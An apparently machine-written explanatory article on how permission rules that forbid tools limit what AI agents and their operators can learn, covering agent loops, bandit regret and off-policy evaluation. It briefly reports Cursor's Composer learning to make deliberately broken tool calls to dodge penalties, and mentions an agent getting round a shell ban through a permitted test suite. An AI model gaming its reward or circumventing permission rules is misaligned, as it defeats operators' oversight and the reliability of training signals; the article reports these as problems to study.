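# Exploration limits in AI agents whose safety rules forbid certain tools

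## How deployed agents choose tools and learn from the results

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, which are external functions such as a web search, a file edit, a payment or an operating system command. Operators, the people and companies that run agents, set permission rules for these calls. These rules run outside the model and allow a call, block it or send it to someone for approval.

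Permission rules exist to prevent harm, but they also limit learning. An agent or its operator learns how useful a tool is mainly by using it and seeing what happens, and a blocked tool produces no results. The operator therefore cannot tell from the agent's own history whether the rule prevents a lot of useful work, makes little difference or prevents serious harm.

In machine learning, an agent's policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses each action in a given situation. These probabilities come from the model's training and the text in its context. A tool's value is the average result of using it on a given kind of task, with any harm counted as a loss. Exploration means choosing an action partly to learn its value.

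### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle of Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The program combines general instructions, tool definitions and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model replies without requesting a tool call.

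Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents the same cycle for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. In its example, a user asks the agent to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests and sees three failures, reads two files, edits one, reruns the tests and reports that they pass.

The permission check happens after the model requests a tool and before the tool runs. In Anthropic's system, code that the operator has written for this check runs first and can refuse the call. The system then applies deny rules, rules that require confirmation, the session's general mode, and allow rules, in that order. Calls that are still undecided go to the operator's application, which may ask a person. Some products send certain calls to a second model instead. Deny rules apply even in the mode that otherwise approves nearly every call.

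After a tool call is refused, the agent's loop continues. The model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's output and, according to Anthropic, typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The transcript therefore contains the request and the refusal, but not what the call would have done.

Permission rules can also affect what the model requests in the first place. Bolin explains that Codex puts a description of its permissions in the prompt, including which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask before running a command. A model told that the network is off limits may never request network access, so the number of refusals is a poor measure of how often a forbidden tool would have been useful.

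### Where learning happens after deployment

Within a session, an agent adapts constantly because each result shapes its next request. By default, little of this adaptation carries over to later sessions. Anthropic notes that every session of Claude Code, its coding agent, begins with a fresh context window, which is the text the model can take into account. A result can influence later sessions only if it is saved. It can go into the model's weights through retraining, into written memory or instructions, or into a separate component that ranks tools by their past results.

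Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its Composer model on data from user sessions, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text), turns users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts the model's weights and tests the new version before release, in a cycle that takes about five hours. In its own comparison for Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

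The same account reports that Cursor at first discarded sessions in which the model had made an invalid tool call. Because a discarded session carried no penalty, Composer learned to make deliberately broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. They could remove the filter that caused this gap in the data once they noticed it, but removing a filter would not fill the gap left by a blocked tool, because its results were never produced. Cursor also tries to train each version on sessions generated by that same version, so the next version learns nothing about a tool the current one cannot use, except what carries over from similar tools.

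Written memory is cheaper and easier to inspect. According to Anthropic, Claude Code starts each session by loading instructions that people write and notes that the agent writes from users' corrections and preferences. Anthropic has since added "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, extracts patterns and tidies the stored notes. The company's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces it as a research preview.

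This kind of memory influences the model but does not bind it. A note advising against a tool makes the agent less likely to request it, while a permission rule prevents the tool from running. If a tool is blocked, notes drawn from past sessions can only record refusals. But a person can easily bring in outside evidence by writing instructions based on what they know from other sources.

The remaining possibility is to leave the language model alone and train a small ranker beside it. Chen and Liao (2026), in *RATED*, built one for a catalogue of 5,172 tools collected from four open-source platforms. For each request the system picks the ten tools whose descriptions match best and gives each a score:

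score = 0.75 × text match + 0.15 × record score + 0.10 × catalogue score

The agent runs the tool with the highest score and records a 1 for success or a 0 for an error or timeout. Only the chosen tool's record changes. Older results count for less with each update, so the ranking can change quickly when a tool breaks.

A tool with no record still gets a score, and how it gets one matters here. The catalogue score is a weighted average of three things: how well the tool's name agrees with its description (weight 0.5), a fixed rating for the platform it came from (0.3), and the length of its description and tags (0.2). None of them involves running the tool. The record score starts from this catalogue score and adds a bonus for uncertainty, given by

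bonus = α √(xᵀA⁻¹x)

where x is a list of numbers of total length 1 that represents the request, A summarises the requests on which the system has already tried the tool, and α is a setting that Chen and Liao fixed at 0.1. For an untried tool A is the identity matrix, so the bonus is exactly 0.1, whatever the tool. After the weight of 0.15 it adds 0.015 to the final score. A rival with no bonus at all would need a text match only 0.02 higher to cancel it. RATED does explore, then, but timidly, and its opinion of an untried tool is essentially an opinion of the tool's paperwork.

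Chen and Liao tested recovery from failures by simulating an outage that disabled 30% of the tools needed for the test requests. With feedback, RATED picked a disabled tool in 2.9% of selections, compared with 19.4% without it. Feedback raised the success rate much less, from 78.7% to 82.1%, and a simple method that tries up to three candidates in turn reached 82.9%. These results are decent evidence that feedback steers a ranker away from tools that have stopped working. The experiment doesn't show that the catalogue score predicts how an untried tool will perform, and Chen and Liao leave tests on newly added tools and on live agents to future work.

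A tool ranker that learns from execution records can misjudge a forbidden tool. If the system logs refusals as errors, the tool will look unreliable when it was only unavailable. And if the records show only whether each call ran successfully, they leave out harm, so a command that deletes the wrong folder without an error message counts as a success.

### When the operator is the learner

Many deployed agents do not learn by themselves in any of these ways. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed agents and surveyed practitioners about 86 deployed systems. Fourteen of the 20 teams used models as supplied, and only one used a model trained by reinforcement learning (training that makes actions more likely when good results follow them). In the survey, people wrote 79% of the prompts, alone or with a language model's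 help, while automatic optimisers produced 9%. Evaluation included human checking for 74% of the systems.

These figures date from April to November 2025, and the sample leaned towards the researchers' own professional networks. The exact shares have probably changed since, particularly as suppliers add memory features, but the pattern is clear enough. In such deployments, a person learns from the results by reading transcripts and complaints and comparing versions, then changes the agent's policy by rewriting the prompt or changing the model.

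The operator usually sets the limits on tools as well. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed described agents that could read systems but not alter them, and agents that reached production systems only through a restricted interface. One agent wrote bug reports for engineers but could not act on the production system. These precautions are sensible, but they also prevent the agent from producing the evidence the operator would need to relax them.

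### A running example, treated as a bandit problem

Suppose a software agent handles 10,000 tasks a month. Its default tools, the permitted ones whose value the operator already knows well, succeed on 80% of them. A permission rule forbids shell access, the ability to type operating-system commands. The shell's success rate on these tasks is unknown.

The standard model for a choice like this is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines. A learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, without knowing their average payoffs, and after each choice it sees only the payoff of the arm it chose. In the contextual version, the learner also sees a description of the task before choosing. RATED's ranker is a contextual bandit. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) lists tool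 calling among the parts of a language-model system to which researchers have applied bandit methods.

The difficulty in a bandit problem is balancing exploration and exploitation. Exploitation means choosing the arm that looks best on present evidence. A learner that only exploits can settle permanently on a mediocre arm, but too much exploration wastes trials on information the learner no longer needs.

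Regret measures the price of getting this wrong. It is the total shortfall against always having made the best choice. If μ* is the average payoff of the best arm and μ(aₜ) that of the arm chosen at step t, the regret after T steps is

R(T) = T × μ* − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

Counting only completed tasks, the agent loses 1,000 a month by keeping to its default tools if the shell would succeed on 90% of the tasks. If the shell would succeed on 70%, the default tools are the better choice and the regret is zero. The operator sees the same 8,000 successes in both cases. When harm is counted too, the shell may not be the better choice even at 90%, because a single command that destroys a customer's data could outweigh a great many completed tasks.

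A confidence bound is an upper or lower limit on the true value that holds with a stated probability. For independent tasks that either succeed or fail, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% bounds at a distance of √(ln 40 / 2n) on either side of the observed success rate, where n is the number of trials. A month of using the default tools gives n = 10,000, so an observed rate of 80% has bounds of about 78.6% and 81.4%. With 100 trials, the same rate would have bounds of roughly 66% and 94%. The shell has no trials, so its bounds are 0% and 100%.

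A well-known family of bandit methods always picks the arm with the highest upper bound, because either that arm is good or trying it will soon show that it isn't. Such a method would have this agent try the shell at once, since the shell's upper bound of 100% exceeds 81.4%. This approach suits a slot machine, where a bad pull costs one coin, but the permission rule exists because a bad shell command may do far more harm.

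### Forbidden, never chosen and never mentioned

At the end of the month, the operator finds no shell results in the logs. The rule explains this, but two other conditions would have the same effect, and each requires a different response.

A forbidden tool has zero probability of running, however highly the model ranks it. More time, better prompting, or a more exploratory policy will not change that.

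An agent may also never choose a tool it is permitted to use, perhaps because training or the prompt favours others. The probability of choosing it can be tiny without being zero. If the agent would use the shell on one task in 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that it wouldn't use it at all in a month of 10,000 tasks. The operator can get results from such a tool by telling the agent to use it, without changing any rules.

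An agent also cannot sensibly request a tool that is missing from its prompt, however useful the tool might be. Agents with large catalogues leave tools out by design. Anthropic reports that agents select tools less accurately once they have more than 30 to 50 loaded, so its SDK by default withholds most definitions until the agent searches for them, then loads up to five per search. At the start, according to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the model's context holds only the search tool and the definitions that the developer chose to load in advance. A tool with a vague description may never turn up in a search. RATED has a similar limit, because it cannot choose a tool outside the ten best text matches, however good that tool's record.

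Anthropic's permission settings let an operator either deny a tool's calls or hide the tool from the model. Hiding it avoids wasted requests but also removes the refusals, which were at least a rough sign of demand for the tool. Restrictions can also overlap. An operator who lifts the ban on shell access but forgets that the prompt still describes the shell as unavailable may wait another month and again find no shell requests in the logs. To tell whether a tool was hidden, denied or never requested, the operator needs a log of which tools the model could see on each task, which calls it requested, and the decision on each request.

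## Why the value of an untried tool cannot be read from the agent's record

In the running example, the operator's log covers 10,000 tasks a month but contains no shell results. The log records results only for actions the agent took, and the agent never uses the shell while the rule stands. The log would look the same whether the shell would have succeeded on every task or on none of them, so cleverer analysis of it cannot show how well the shell would have worked.

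Operators should check that this description fits their own system, because the log can sometimes hold evidence about the shell despite the rule. For instance, an engineer may run the same command by hand and the result may be logged, or the agent may get round the rule by running a permitted test suite that can itself execute commands. If the rule works and nobody else's results reach the log, operators cannot learn the shell's value from the log, however long it is. They might still learn about it from documentation or from similar tools.

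### Full support

Estimating how a new policy would perform from data that a different policy produced goes by the name of off-policy evaluation. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, set out the condition that the standard methods need, which they call full support. Let x stand for a task and a for an action. Let π₀(a|x) be the probability that the recorded policy took action a on task x, and π(a|x) the same probability under the new policy. The recorded policy has full support for the new one if

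π₀(a|x) > 0 wherever π(a|x) > 0

The recorded policy, π₀, must have had some chance of doing everything the new policy might do. For an agent, π₀ has to include the effect of the permission rule. A model might request the shell on 5% of tasks, but if the rule blocks every request, the probability of a shell result is still zero.

Given full support, the usual method is the inverse-propensity estimator. For n recorded tasks with results r₁ to rₙ, it is

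estimated value of π = (1/n) × Σ [π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ)] × rᵢ

Each recorded result is weighted by the new policy's probability of taking that action divided by the agent's. If the agent used a tool on 10% of tasks and the new policy would use it on 50%, every result from that tool counts five times. The estimate is right on average if, on every task, the agent had some chance of taking each action the new policy might take.

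Without full support it is wrong on average, and Sachdeva and colleagues derive by how much. Write U(x) for the actions that had zero probability on task x, and v(x,a) for the true average result of action a on that task. Then

bias = −E[ Σ π(a|x) × v(x,a) ], summed over the actions in U(x)

where E is the average over tasks. The estimator leaves out everything that the new policy would gain or lose from unsupported actions, which amounts to entering a zero for each of them. Recording more tasks reduces random error but leaves this bias as it was.

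Their Theorem 1 describes how bad the consequences can be. It uses a quantity called support divergence, D(π), which is the average share of a policy's choices that would go to unsupported actions. Suppose a learner compares a set of candidate policies that includes the recorded one, and picks whichever has the highest estimate. The theorem states that for some pattern of results, even unlimited data can leave the learner with a policy that falls short of the best candidate by at least

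(highest possible result − lowest possible result) × largest D among the candidates

The proof constructs such a pattern by giving every supported action the minimum reward and every unsupported action the maximum. The data then contain only minimum rewards, and the learner has no reason to leave the recorded policy. As printed, the proof works when rewards are never negative. When rewards are never positive, swapping the two values gives the same gap, but the learner makes the opposite mistake and moves to unsupported actions, which are the worst available.

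In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, results run from −1 to 0, a good policy has a true value of −0.1, and a bad one has a true value of −0.7. Suppose the good policy uses only supported actions, while the bad one puts 60% of its choices on unsupported actions that always score −1. Those actions account for −0.6 of the bad policy's true value, and its other choices account for −0.1. The estimator omits the −0.6, so it scores both policies at −0.1 and the learner may pick either. If the bad policy put 65% of its choices on such actions and its true value were still −0.7, its estimate would be −0.05 and the learner would choose it. Unlimited data would make the estimates more precise but would not correct this error.

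### From 40% to 90%

The operator is considering a policy that would use the shell for a random half of tasks and the default tools for the rest. The default tools succeed on 80% of tasks, so their half would add 40 percentage points to the overall success rate. The shell's half could add anywhere from 0 to 50. The policy would therefore succeed on between 40% and 90% of tasks, and every figure in that range fits the log equally well.

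Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, treat the missing data in the same way and report a range where the data cannot settle on a number. Ranges that assume only a minimum and a maximum result are known as Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. For a comparison between two policies, Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, a working paper without peer review, gives the width of the range as

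width = (highest result − lowest result) × E[ Σ |π(a|x) − π_current(a|x)| ], summed over unsupported actions

Here the two policies differ by 0.5 in how often they use the shell, so the formula gives a range 50 points wide, regardless of how many tasks were recorded. A month of data puts the default tools' success rate between 78.6% and 81.4%, and this uncertainty widens the range to about 39% to 91%. More data of the same kind would narrow the range to 40% to 90%, but no further.

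The inverse-propensity estimate for this policy is 40%. The recorded policy always used the default tools and the new one would use them half the time, so each of the 8,000 successes counts as 0.5, and 4,000 out of 10,000 is 40%. This estimate is the bottom of the range, but it looks like a precise measurement. The policy would succeed on 85% of tasks if the shell's true success rate is 90%, and on 75% if the shell's rate is 70%.

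Now suppose the operator thinks of the job as avoiding failures, and scores a success as 0 and a failure as −1. The default tools average −0.2. For a policy that sends every task to the shell, every recorded result has a weight of zero, so the estimated score is 0, the best possible. The same policy also gets 0 on the original scale, where that is the worst possible score. From the same log, an operator who counts successes would keep the ban and one who counts failures would lift it. This problem can arise in practice in safety work, where people often record harm as a negative number and its absence as zero.

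A common variant, the self-normalised estimator, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of tasks. This removes the dependence on the scale, but the estimate for the half-and-half policy is 80%, which is correct only if the shell performs exactly as well as the default tools. For the policy that always uses the shell, the estimate is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

An operator can use the log to measure the size of the gap before trusting any estimate. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the average weight and the support divergence add up to 1 in expectation. In this example the average weight is 0.5, so the log has no evidence for half of the proposed policy's choices.

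Li points out that when two policies would use an untried tool equally often on the same tasks, the tool's unknown value cancels out of the difference between their values. The operator can therefore compare two prompts that both keep the agent from using the shell, provided the log has adequate data on the other tools they use. Li tested this on public tool-calling tasks with a policy that departed from a baseline only where the data supported both choices. The data identified the difference in all five runs, but not the value of either policy. However, the samples were small, and Li's statistical bounds did not certify an improvement in any of the 15 experiments on those tasks.

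### What the ban costs

If v is the shell's true success rate, the ban costs the operator

10,000 × (v − 0.8) tasks a month, or nothing if v is below 0.8

If the shell would succeed on 90% of tasks, keeping to the default tools loses 1,000 tasks a month, or 12,000 a year. This loss is the agent's regret, and the log is consistent with any value from 0 to 2,000 tasks a month. A learner that could try the shell would make fewer mistakes as it learned, but a mistaken ban loses the same number of tasks every month it lasts. These figures exclude any harm the shell might do.

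In experiments, withholding tools has sometimes sharply reduced an agent's success and sometimes done no detectable harm. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) describes a test in which an agent attempted 67 tasks with different sets of read-only tools. It succeeded on 67% when given only the tools each task required. Removing one required tool cut this to 24%. Adding four unneeded tools gave 58%, but with so few tasks, the difference from 67% could easily be chance. The experimenters could tell a harmful restriction from a harmless one because they ran the agent with each set of tools. The operator in the running example cannot make that comparison because they have run the agent with only one set.

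### What a refused call records

A refused call leaves a request in the log but no outcome. The shell's result on that task should be recorded as "missing". Many systems have no such entry, so a learner has to treat the refusal as some other result.

Counting a blocked request as a failure is the most damaging way to record it. Suppose the agent requests the shell on 500 tasks in a month and the rule blocks every request. A learner that scores refusals as failures has 500 trials and no successes. From those figures, the Hoeffding formula would put the shell's success rate below about 6% with 95% confidence. The true bounds are still 0% and 100%, because the shell never ran. If the operator later lifts the ban, the learner will avoid the shell because of these false failures, and so won't collect the results that could correct the error.

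Partial refusals distort the ranking in a less obvious way. In one of Li's simulations, the system withdrew permission on 12% of tasks after the agent had seen its options. Li's test confirmed that models trained on the complete returns learn a value of zero for a revoked call. Zero accurately records what the call returned, but it mixes the tool's usefulness with the chance of getting permission. At that refusal rate, a shell that succeeded on 90% of the tasks where it ran would score 0.88 × 90%, or 79.2%. It would rank just below the default tools even though it outperforms them when it runs.

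The learner can also overestimate the value of a refused tool. After a refusal, an agent often completes the task another way. If the learner then labels every step of the session a success, the refused shell call gets credit for what the default tools did. Li warns against copying the final label to every step even in ordinary multi-step tasks, because the first action changes everything that follows it.

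Refusals are still worth recording because they show where the agent tried to use the tool. Suppose the agent finished 400 of those 500 tasks by other means. If lifting the ban would lead it to use the shell on exactly the same 500 tasks, it could gain at most 100 successes a month, far fewer than the 2,000 that the log otherwise allows. This limit assumes that the agent requests the shell as often under the ban as it would without it, which is doubtful if the prompt describes the shell as unavailable.

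### Documentation, similar tools and prior knowledge

The main objection to the argument is that the agent has information about the shell before ever using it. The shell has a manual and resembles other tools, and the language model has read a great deal about shell commands. But this information comes from outside the log, and the log cannot be used to check whether it holds for the operator's own tasks.

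Li illustrates both points with an experiment in a simulated workplace, where agents had eleven tools and read documents, closed tickets and applied discounts. The score was task success minus costs and a penalty for unsafe outcomes. When the log contained some trials of every tool, the best learned policy scored 0.51. When Li left three useful tools out of the log but still permitted their use, the best learned policy scored 0.36. Hand-written rules based on what each tool was supposed to do scored 0.50 in both cases.

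Knowledge from outside the log was therefore more useful than an incomplete log. The test conditions were favorable, since the person who wrote the rules had also built the tools, and real documentation is often wrong or out of date. More importantly, the value of the rules could not be identified from the incomplete log in any of the five runs, because the rules used the three tools missing from it. Li knew their score only from running them in the simulator.

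Similarity between tools can help estimate an untried tool's value under fairly strict conditions. *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that a system had never taken in any situation. It describes each action by its features, such as the characters, title position and title size of a film thumbnail. A new thumbnail may combine features that have all appeared before in other combinations. The method can estimate its value without bias only if every feature appeared in the data for every type of user and the features' effects add up. A small group of features may interact, but the data must then also cover that group's combinations.

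They tested the approach on records from a video app that included nearly every user's response to every video, so they could hide some videos from the learner and check its choices afterwards. Ordinary regression on features did no better than picking at random among the hidden videos. Their own method did much better, so extrapolation across actions is possible. But regression had worked reasonably well on their synthetic data, and a learner with only the incomplete log would not have known that it would fail on the real data.

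The shell fits these conditions badly. Reading a file through the shell is much like reading it through a file tool, so results from one may well carry over to the other. But the shell can also run arbitrary programs, which the permitted tools may not be able to do. This ability is the main reason both for wanting the shell and for forbidding it.

Errors in predicting the value of untried actions also bias a learner's choices. It picks the action with the highest predicted value, so it tends to pick one whose value is overestimated. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) reports this kind of selection error in an experiment with ten actions, three of which were missing from the data for each task. It also notes that some of the missing actions were the best ones, and that a model could infer this because the same linear rule determined every action's value from its description. When such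 a rule exists, avoiding every untried action is therefore also a mistake.

The language model itself can supply the guess. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) uses this approach for tools that rarely appear in the logs. A model receives the task so far, the tool that the agent used and a plausible alternative. It generates a short continuation for each tool and predicts whether that continuation would complete the task. These forecasts may be quite good for familiar commands, but a model that wrongly assumes a program is installed on the server will predict that the command succeeds. If an operator begins the month with a forecast of 85% for the shell, the forecast will still be 85% at the end, because 10,000 results from other tools do not test it.

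Results from similar tasks are a more reliable guide than results from similar tools, if the agent has used the shell on some of those tasks. Khan and colleagues assume that a tool's average result cannot change too quickly from one task to another. The results on two tasks can then differ by at most L × d, where d measures how different the tasks are and L is the fastest rate of change that the analyst considers plausible. Suppose that the shell succeeds on 85% of the tasks where the operator allows it, and that a forbidden task differs enough from them for L × d to equal 10 points. The shell's success rate on the forbidden task then lies between 75% and 95%. The analyst has to choose L and the measure of difference, but can vary L to see how quickly the range widens. Under a total ban, the agent has no shell results to start from, so the success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

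### Three responses to missing support

Sachdeva and colleagues examine three ways of learning from a log with gaps. The simplest is to bar the new policy from choosing unsupported actions. This removes the bias completely, but the learner could never choose the shell, even after the operator lifted the rule, because the log has no evidence about it.

Another response is to fill the gaps with predicted results. The estimator then has a bias of

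E[ Σ π(a|x) × (predicted result − true result) ], summed over unsupported actions

The extrapolation error depends on how wrong the prediction is and how often the new policy would rely on it. For example, an operator whose default tools succeed on 80% of tasks might consider a policy that uses the shell for half of tasks and the default tools for the rest. If the operator predicts that the shell will succeed on 85% of tasks and the true figure is 70%, the policy's estimated success rate is 82.5%, but its true rate is 75%. The operator would adopt the policy even though it performs worse than the default tools alone.

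A cautious operator can instead assume the lowest possible result for every unsupported action. On a scale from 0 to 1, this gives the same 40% as the uncorrected estimator, and on the scale from −1 to 0, it keeps the untried shell from getting a perfect score. The popular doubly robust estimator, which uses observed results to correct a prediction, doesn't solve the problem. An unsupported action has no observed results, so its prediction goes uncorrected.

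Sachdeva and colleagues' third response is to restrict the learner to policies that use unsupported actions for no more than a chosen share, κ, of their decisions. With κ at 5%, the new policy could send at most 500 tasks a month to the untried shell, and the missing results could shift the policy's estimated success rate by at most 5 percentage points. This limits the effect of the shell's unknown value but does not reveal that value.

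The experiments compared these methods on two datasets. The first was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The ten labels served as actions, the right label had a reward of 1, and the data included only the result of the label that a partly trained policy chose. Every probability below 1% was set to zero to create gaps. The second dataset came from credit-card transactions and had eight actions and rewards on a continuous scale.

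Restricting the actions did badly on both, probably because it often removed the best action. Predicting the missing results tended to do better than entering the minimum. Policy restriction and the doubly robust method did well throughout. On CIFAR-10, the policies learned with policy restriction labelled 88.4% of test images correctly when 43% of the actions lacked support, and 84.7% when 81% did. Sachdeva and colleagues then weakened the prediction model by hiding some input features from it. The methods that relied on predictions became much less accurate, while the accuracy of policy restriction, which uses no predictions, did not change.

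These results are encouraging for an operator who forbids the shell on some tasks and allows it on others, but they are much weaker evidence about a ban that covers every task. A label that had no support for one photograph had support for others, so the learner had seen each label succeed somewhere. Kishimoto and colleagues draw this distinction and argue that methods designed for actions missing in some situations cannot handle actions missing in all of them. Policy restriction has a further difficulty under a total ban, because even if the learner allots 5% of tasks to the shell, the rule will block those calls until the operator changes it.

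### When permissions differ between periods

Operators change their rules, so an old log may contain results for a tool that is now forbidden. Kato and Kaneko (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation of Bandit Algorithm from Dependent Samples under Batch Update Policy*, show how to combine data from periods in which different actions were available. In their example, the system can choose actions 1, 2 and 3 in one period and actions 1, 2 and 4 in the next. The method needs each action to have support in at least one period, not in all of them. An operator who allowed the shell in March and banned it in April could therefore use the March results to evaluate a policy that includes it.

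The method assumes that the mix of tasks and the results of each action stay the same across periods, which is a strong assumption for a software agent. The operator may have switched to a newer model since March, and a better model may get better results from the same shell. If the operator banned the shell because the agent had started to work on customers' live systems, the March tasks were also safer than the present ones, and the old results will overstate the shell's value. Kato and Kaneko's main experiments gave every action some probability in every period, so the support for this use of the method is mostly mathematical. To apply the method, an operator needs a log of the rule in force at each time and of the probabilities with which the agent chose among the permitted tools.

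A rule that never changes over time can still produce evidence if it varies between tasks. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) compares cases just on either side of a decision boundary. Suppose the operator gives each task a risk score from 0 to 1, and the agent uses the shell on tasks below 0.3 and the default tools on the rest. Tasks scoring 0.29 and 0.31 are nearly alike, so a difference in their results is probably due to the tools. This comparison gives the shell's advantage for tasks near 0.3. Applying it to a task that scores 0.9 means assuming the advantage is the same at every score. If a tool's dangers grow with the risk of the task, that assumption is least plausible for high-risk tasks, where the operator most needs the answer.

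Both methods need shell results from at least one period or group of tasks. If the shell has been forbidden for every task from the start, the operator has to get evidence by assigning trials or by learning from people and systems that already use it.

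## Forced tool trials in evaluation

If the operator in the running example lifts the ban on shell access, the agent may still not use the shell, because agents often stick to the options they already know. The log would then contain no shell results. A forced trial avoids this problem because the experimenter decides which tasks the agent will do with the shell. The trial can also take place in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the computing environment, where a bad command should not reach customers' systems.

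### Why permission is not enough

Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, gave agents a very simple choice. In each of 50 rounds, an agent gave an arithmetic question to one of two peer agents. One peer answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. The deciding agent did not know these rates, but before each choice it saw how often it had used each peer and how well that peer had done. The researchers did 30 runs, using Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 as the deciding agent.

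All three models tended to pick one peer within the first few rounds, often the worse one, and stay with it to the end. The bandit method described earlier, which picks the option with the highest upper bound, mostly used the better peer but still tried the other occasionally.

Some of this is bad luck, because reliably telling a 60% success rate from a 50% one takes nearly 400 trials of each peer, and no method could be sure after 50 rounds. But the agents stopped testing when they had almost no evidence. If an agent tries each peer once, there is a 20% chance that the worse peer succeeds and the better one fails, and an agent that stops testing then never discovers its mistake. The experiment involved peers rather than tools, and the newest of the three models dates from August 2025. Still, an agent choosing between the shell and its default tools faces the same kind of problem.

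Telling an agent to explore does not always solve the problem. In a larger set of experiments, Choi and colleagues prompted agents to balance exploration and exploitation and gave them the same information that a bandit algorithm used. These agents often did worse than agents that chose peers at random.

Prompting worked better in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models in April 2026. The agents moved around a grid map, seeing only what lay next to the cells they had visited, and had to find and complete subtasks in the right order. When an agent needed to look at new cells, a move counted as an exploration error if it brought the agent no closer to anything useful or took it round in circles. Adding a one-sentence instruction to prioritise exploration raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 63% to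 80%, while an instruction to exploit what it knew lowered the rate to 50%.

The two results probably differ because the tasks do. On the map, the agent can see which cells it has not visited, and one visit settles what is there. Judging the quality of a peer or a tool takes repeated trials because the results are noisy. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, studied this difficulty in a simulated laboratory, where agents had to divide a fixed number of measurements between new candidates and ones they had already tested. Three of the five models spent most of their budget on re-testing. In one of the simulated settings, another model trusted single readings, and every model made a worse final choice than a basic scripted strategy. Giving the models a list of untried candidates reduced the re-testing, so they were re-testing partly because they had run out of new candidates to try.

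Across the models that Park and colleagues tested, the exploration error rate (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for about 95% of the variation in success, while errors in using what the agent already knew accounted for less than 1%. The task design partly explains this, since agents had to find the hidden subtasks before they could reach the goal. Not all the models explored poorly, as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the goal every time.

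Prior knowledge can help or hinder an agent's exploration. The maps used meaningless codes for the subtasks, and in a further test Park and colleagues replaced the codes with familiar cooking steps. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's stayed at 25% and its exploration errors increased. An agent trained on much text about shell commands might therefore use the shell well, or might act on assumptions that it never checks.

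Habit also shapes which tools an agent calls. In *AutoTool*, Jia and Li (2026) recorded 6,014 tool calls across 322 sessions in a simulated science laboratory and measured how predictable each one was. With no information about earlier calls, the uncertainty was 3.50 bits, equivalent to a choice among about 11 equally likely tools. Knowing the previous two calls cut it to 1.93 bits, or about four tools. Much of this habit is sensible. For example, after going to a new room, the agent looked around 88.7% of the time. But the AutoTool system uses these patterns to skip some of the language model's decisions, which reduces computation by up to 30%. When it does so, it chooses only among tools that have followed the same calls before, so a newly permitted tool can be chosen only when the system falls back on the language model.

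Training can itself cause this neglect. In *Clearing the Fog*, Guan, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined agents trained to shop on a simulated website, all based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. An agent trained only on human examples never opened the next page of results, returned to an earlier page or went to the home page. In three agents with further training, these actions made up between 0.11% and 1.04% of all actions. They were also almost absent from the human examples, which showed people going more or less straight to a suitable product. Reinforcement learning could not easily correct this, because it rewards only actions that the agent tries. The problem of missing support described earlier can therefore occur even when no rule forbids an action.

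How much too little exploration hurts performance depends on the task. In *You Know What I Mean* (2026), a test in which agents must work out which item a user is referring to, between 70% and 92% of the stronger models' failures came before the agent had found the right item. Once the agent had found it, it chose it in 87% to 91% of cases. *Aegis* (2025) attributes a smaller share, 27% to 30% of failures in three OpenAI models, to agents not gathering the information they needed. More exploration also requires more tool calls. In the item-finding test, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 explored much less than Gemini 3 Flash and was only slightly less accurate.

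### Training agents to try tools first

Two groups have tried to train agents to explore before they act. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts with an agent that has a familiar search tool and an unfamiliar tool that would actually answer the question. The agent often calls the search tool anyway, probably because it saw that tool often in training.

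In the ToolMaster method, a stronger model writes example sessions in two phases. In the trial phase, the model calls tools with sample inputs to see how they behave. In the execution phase, it uses what it learned to solve the task and corrects its own errors. The researchers keep the sessions that solve the task and follow the instructions, and train a smaller model to imitate them. They then apply reinforcement learning, with one reward for using the correct format and another for a correct final answer.

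On a benchmark of everyday online tools, ToolMaster raised the success rate of the small model Qwen2.5-7B from 43% to 66%, compared with 60% for GPT-4o. The gain carried over to other sets of tools. The model went from 69% to 86% on questions about a film database and from 17% to 37% on a test that required chains of tools.

Only part of this improvement comes from trying tools first. When Gao and colleagues trained the model on ordinary solutions, without trials or self-correction, it still reached 61.5%. In a separate comparison before reinforcement learning, removing only the trial phase lowered the success rate from 59.7% to 55.4%. The trial phase's contribution is useful but much smaller than the headline improvement. Another language model judged success on the main benchmark, and the scores did not measure harm.

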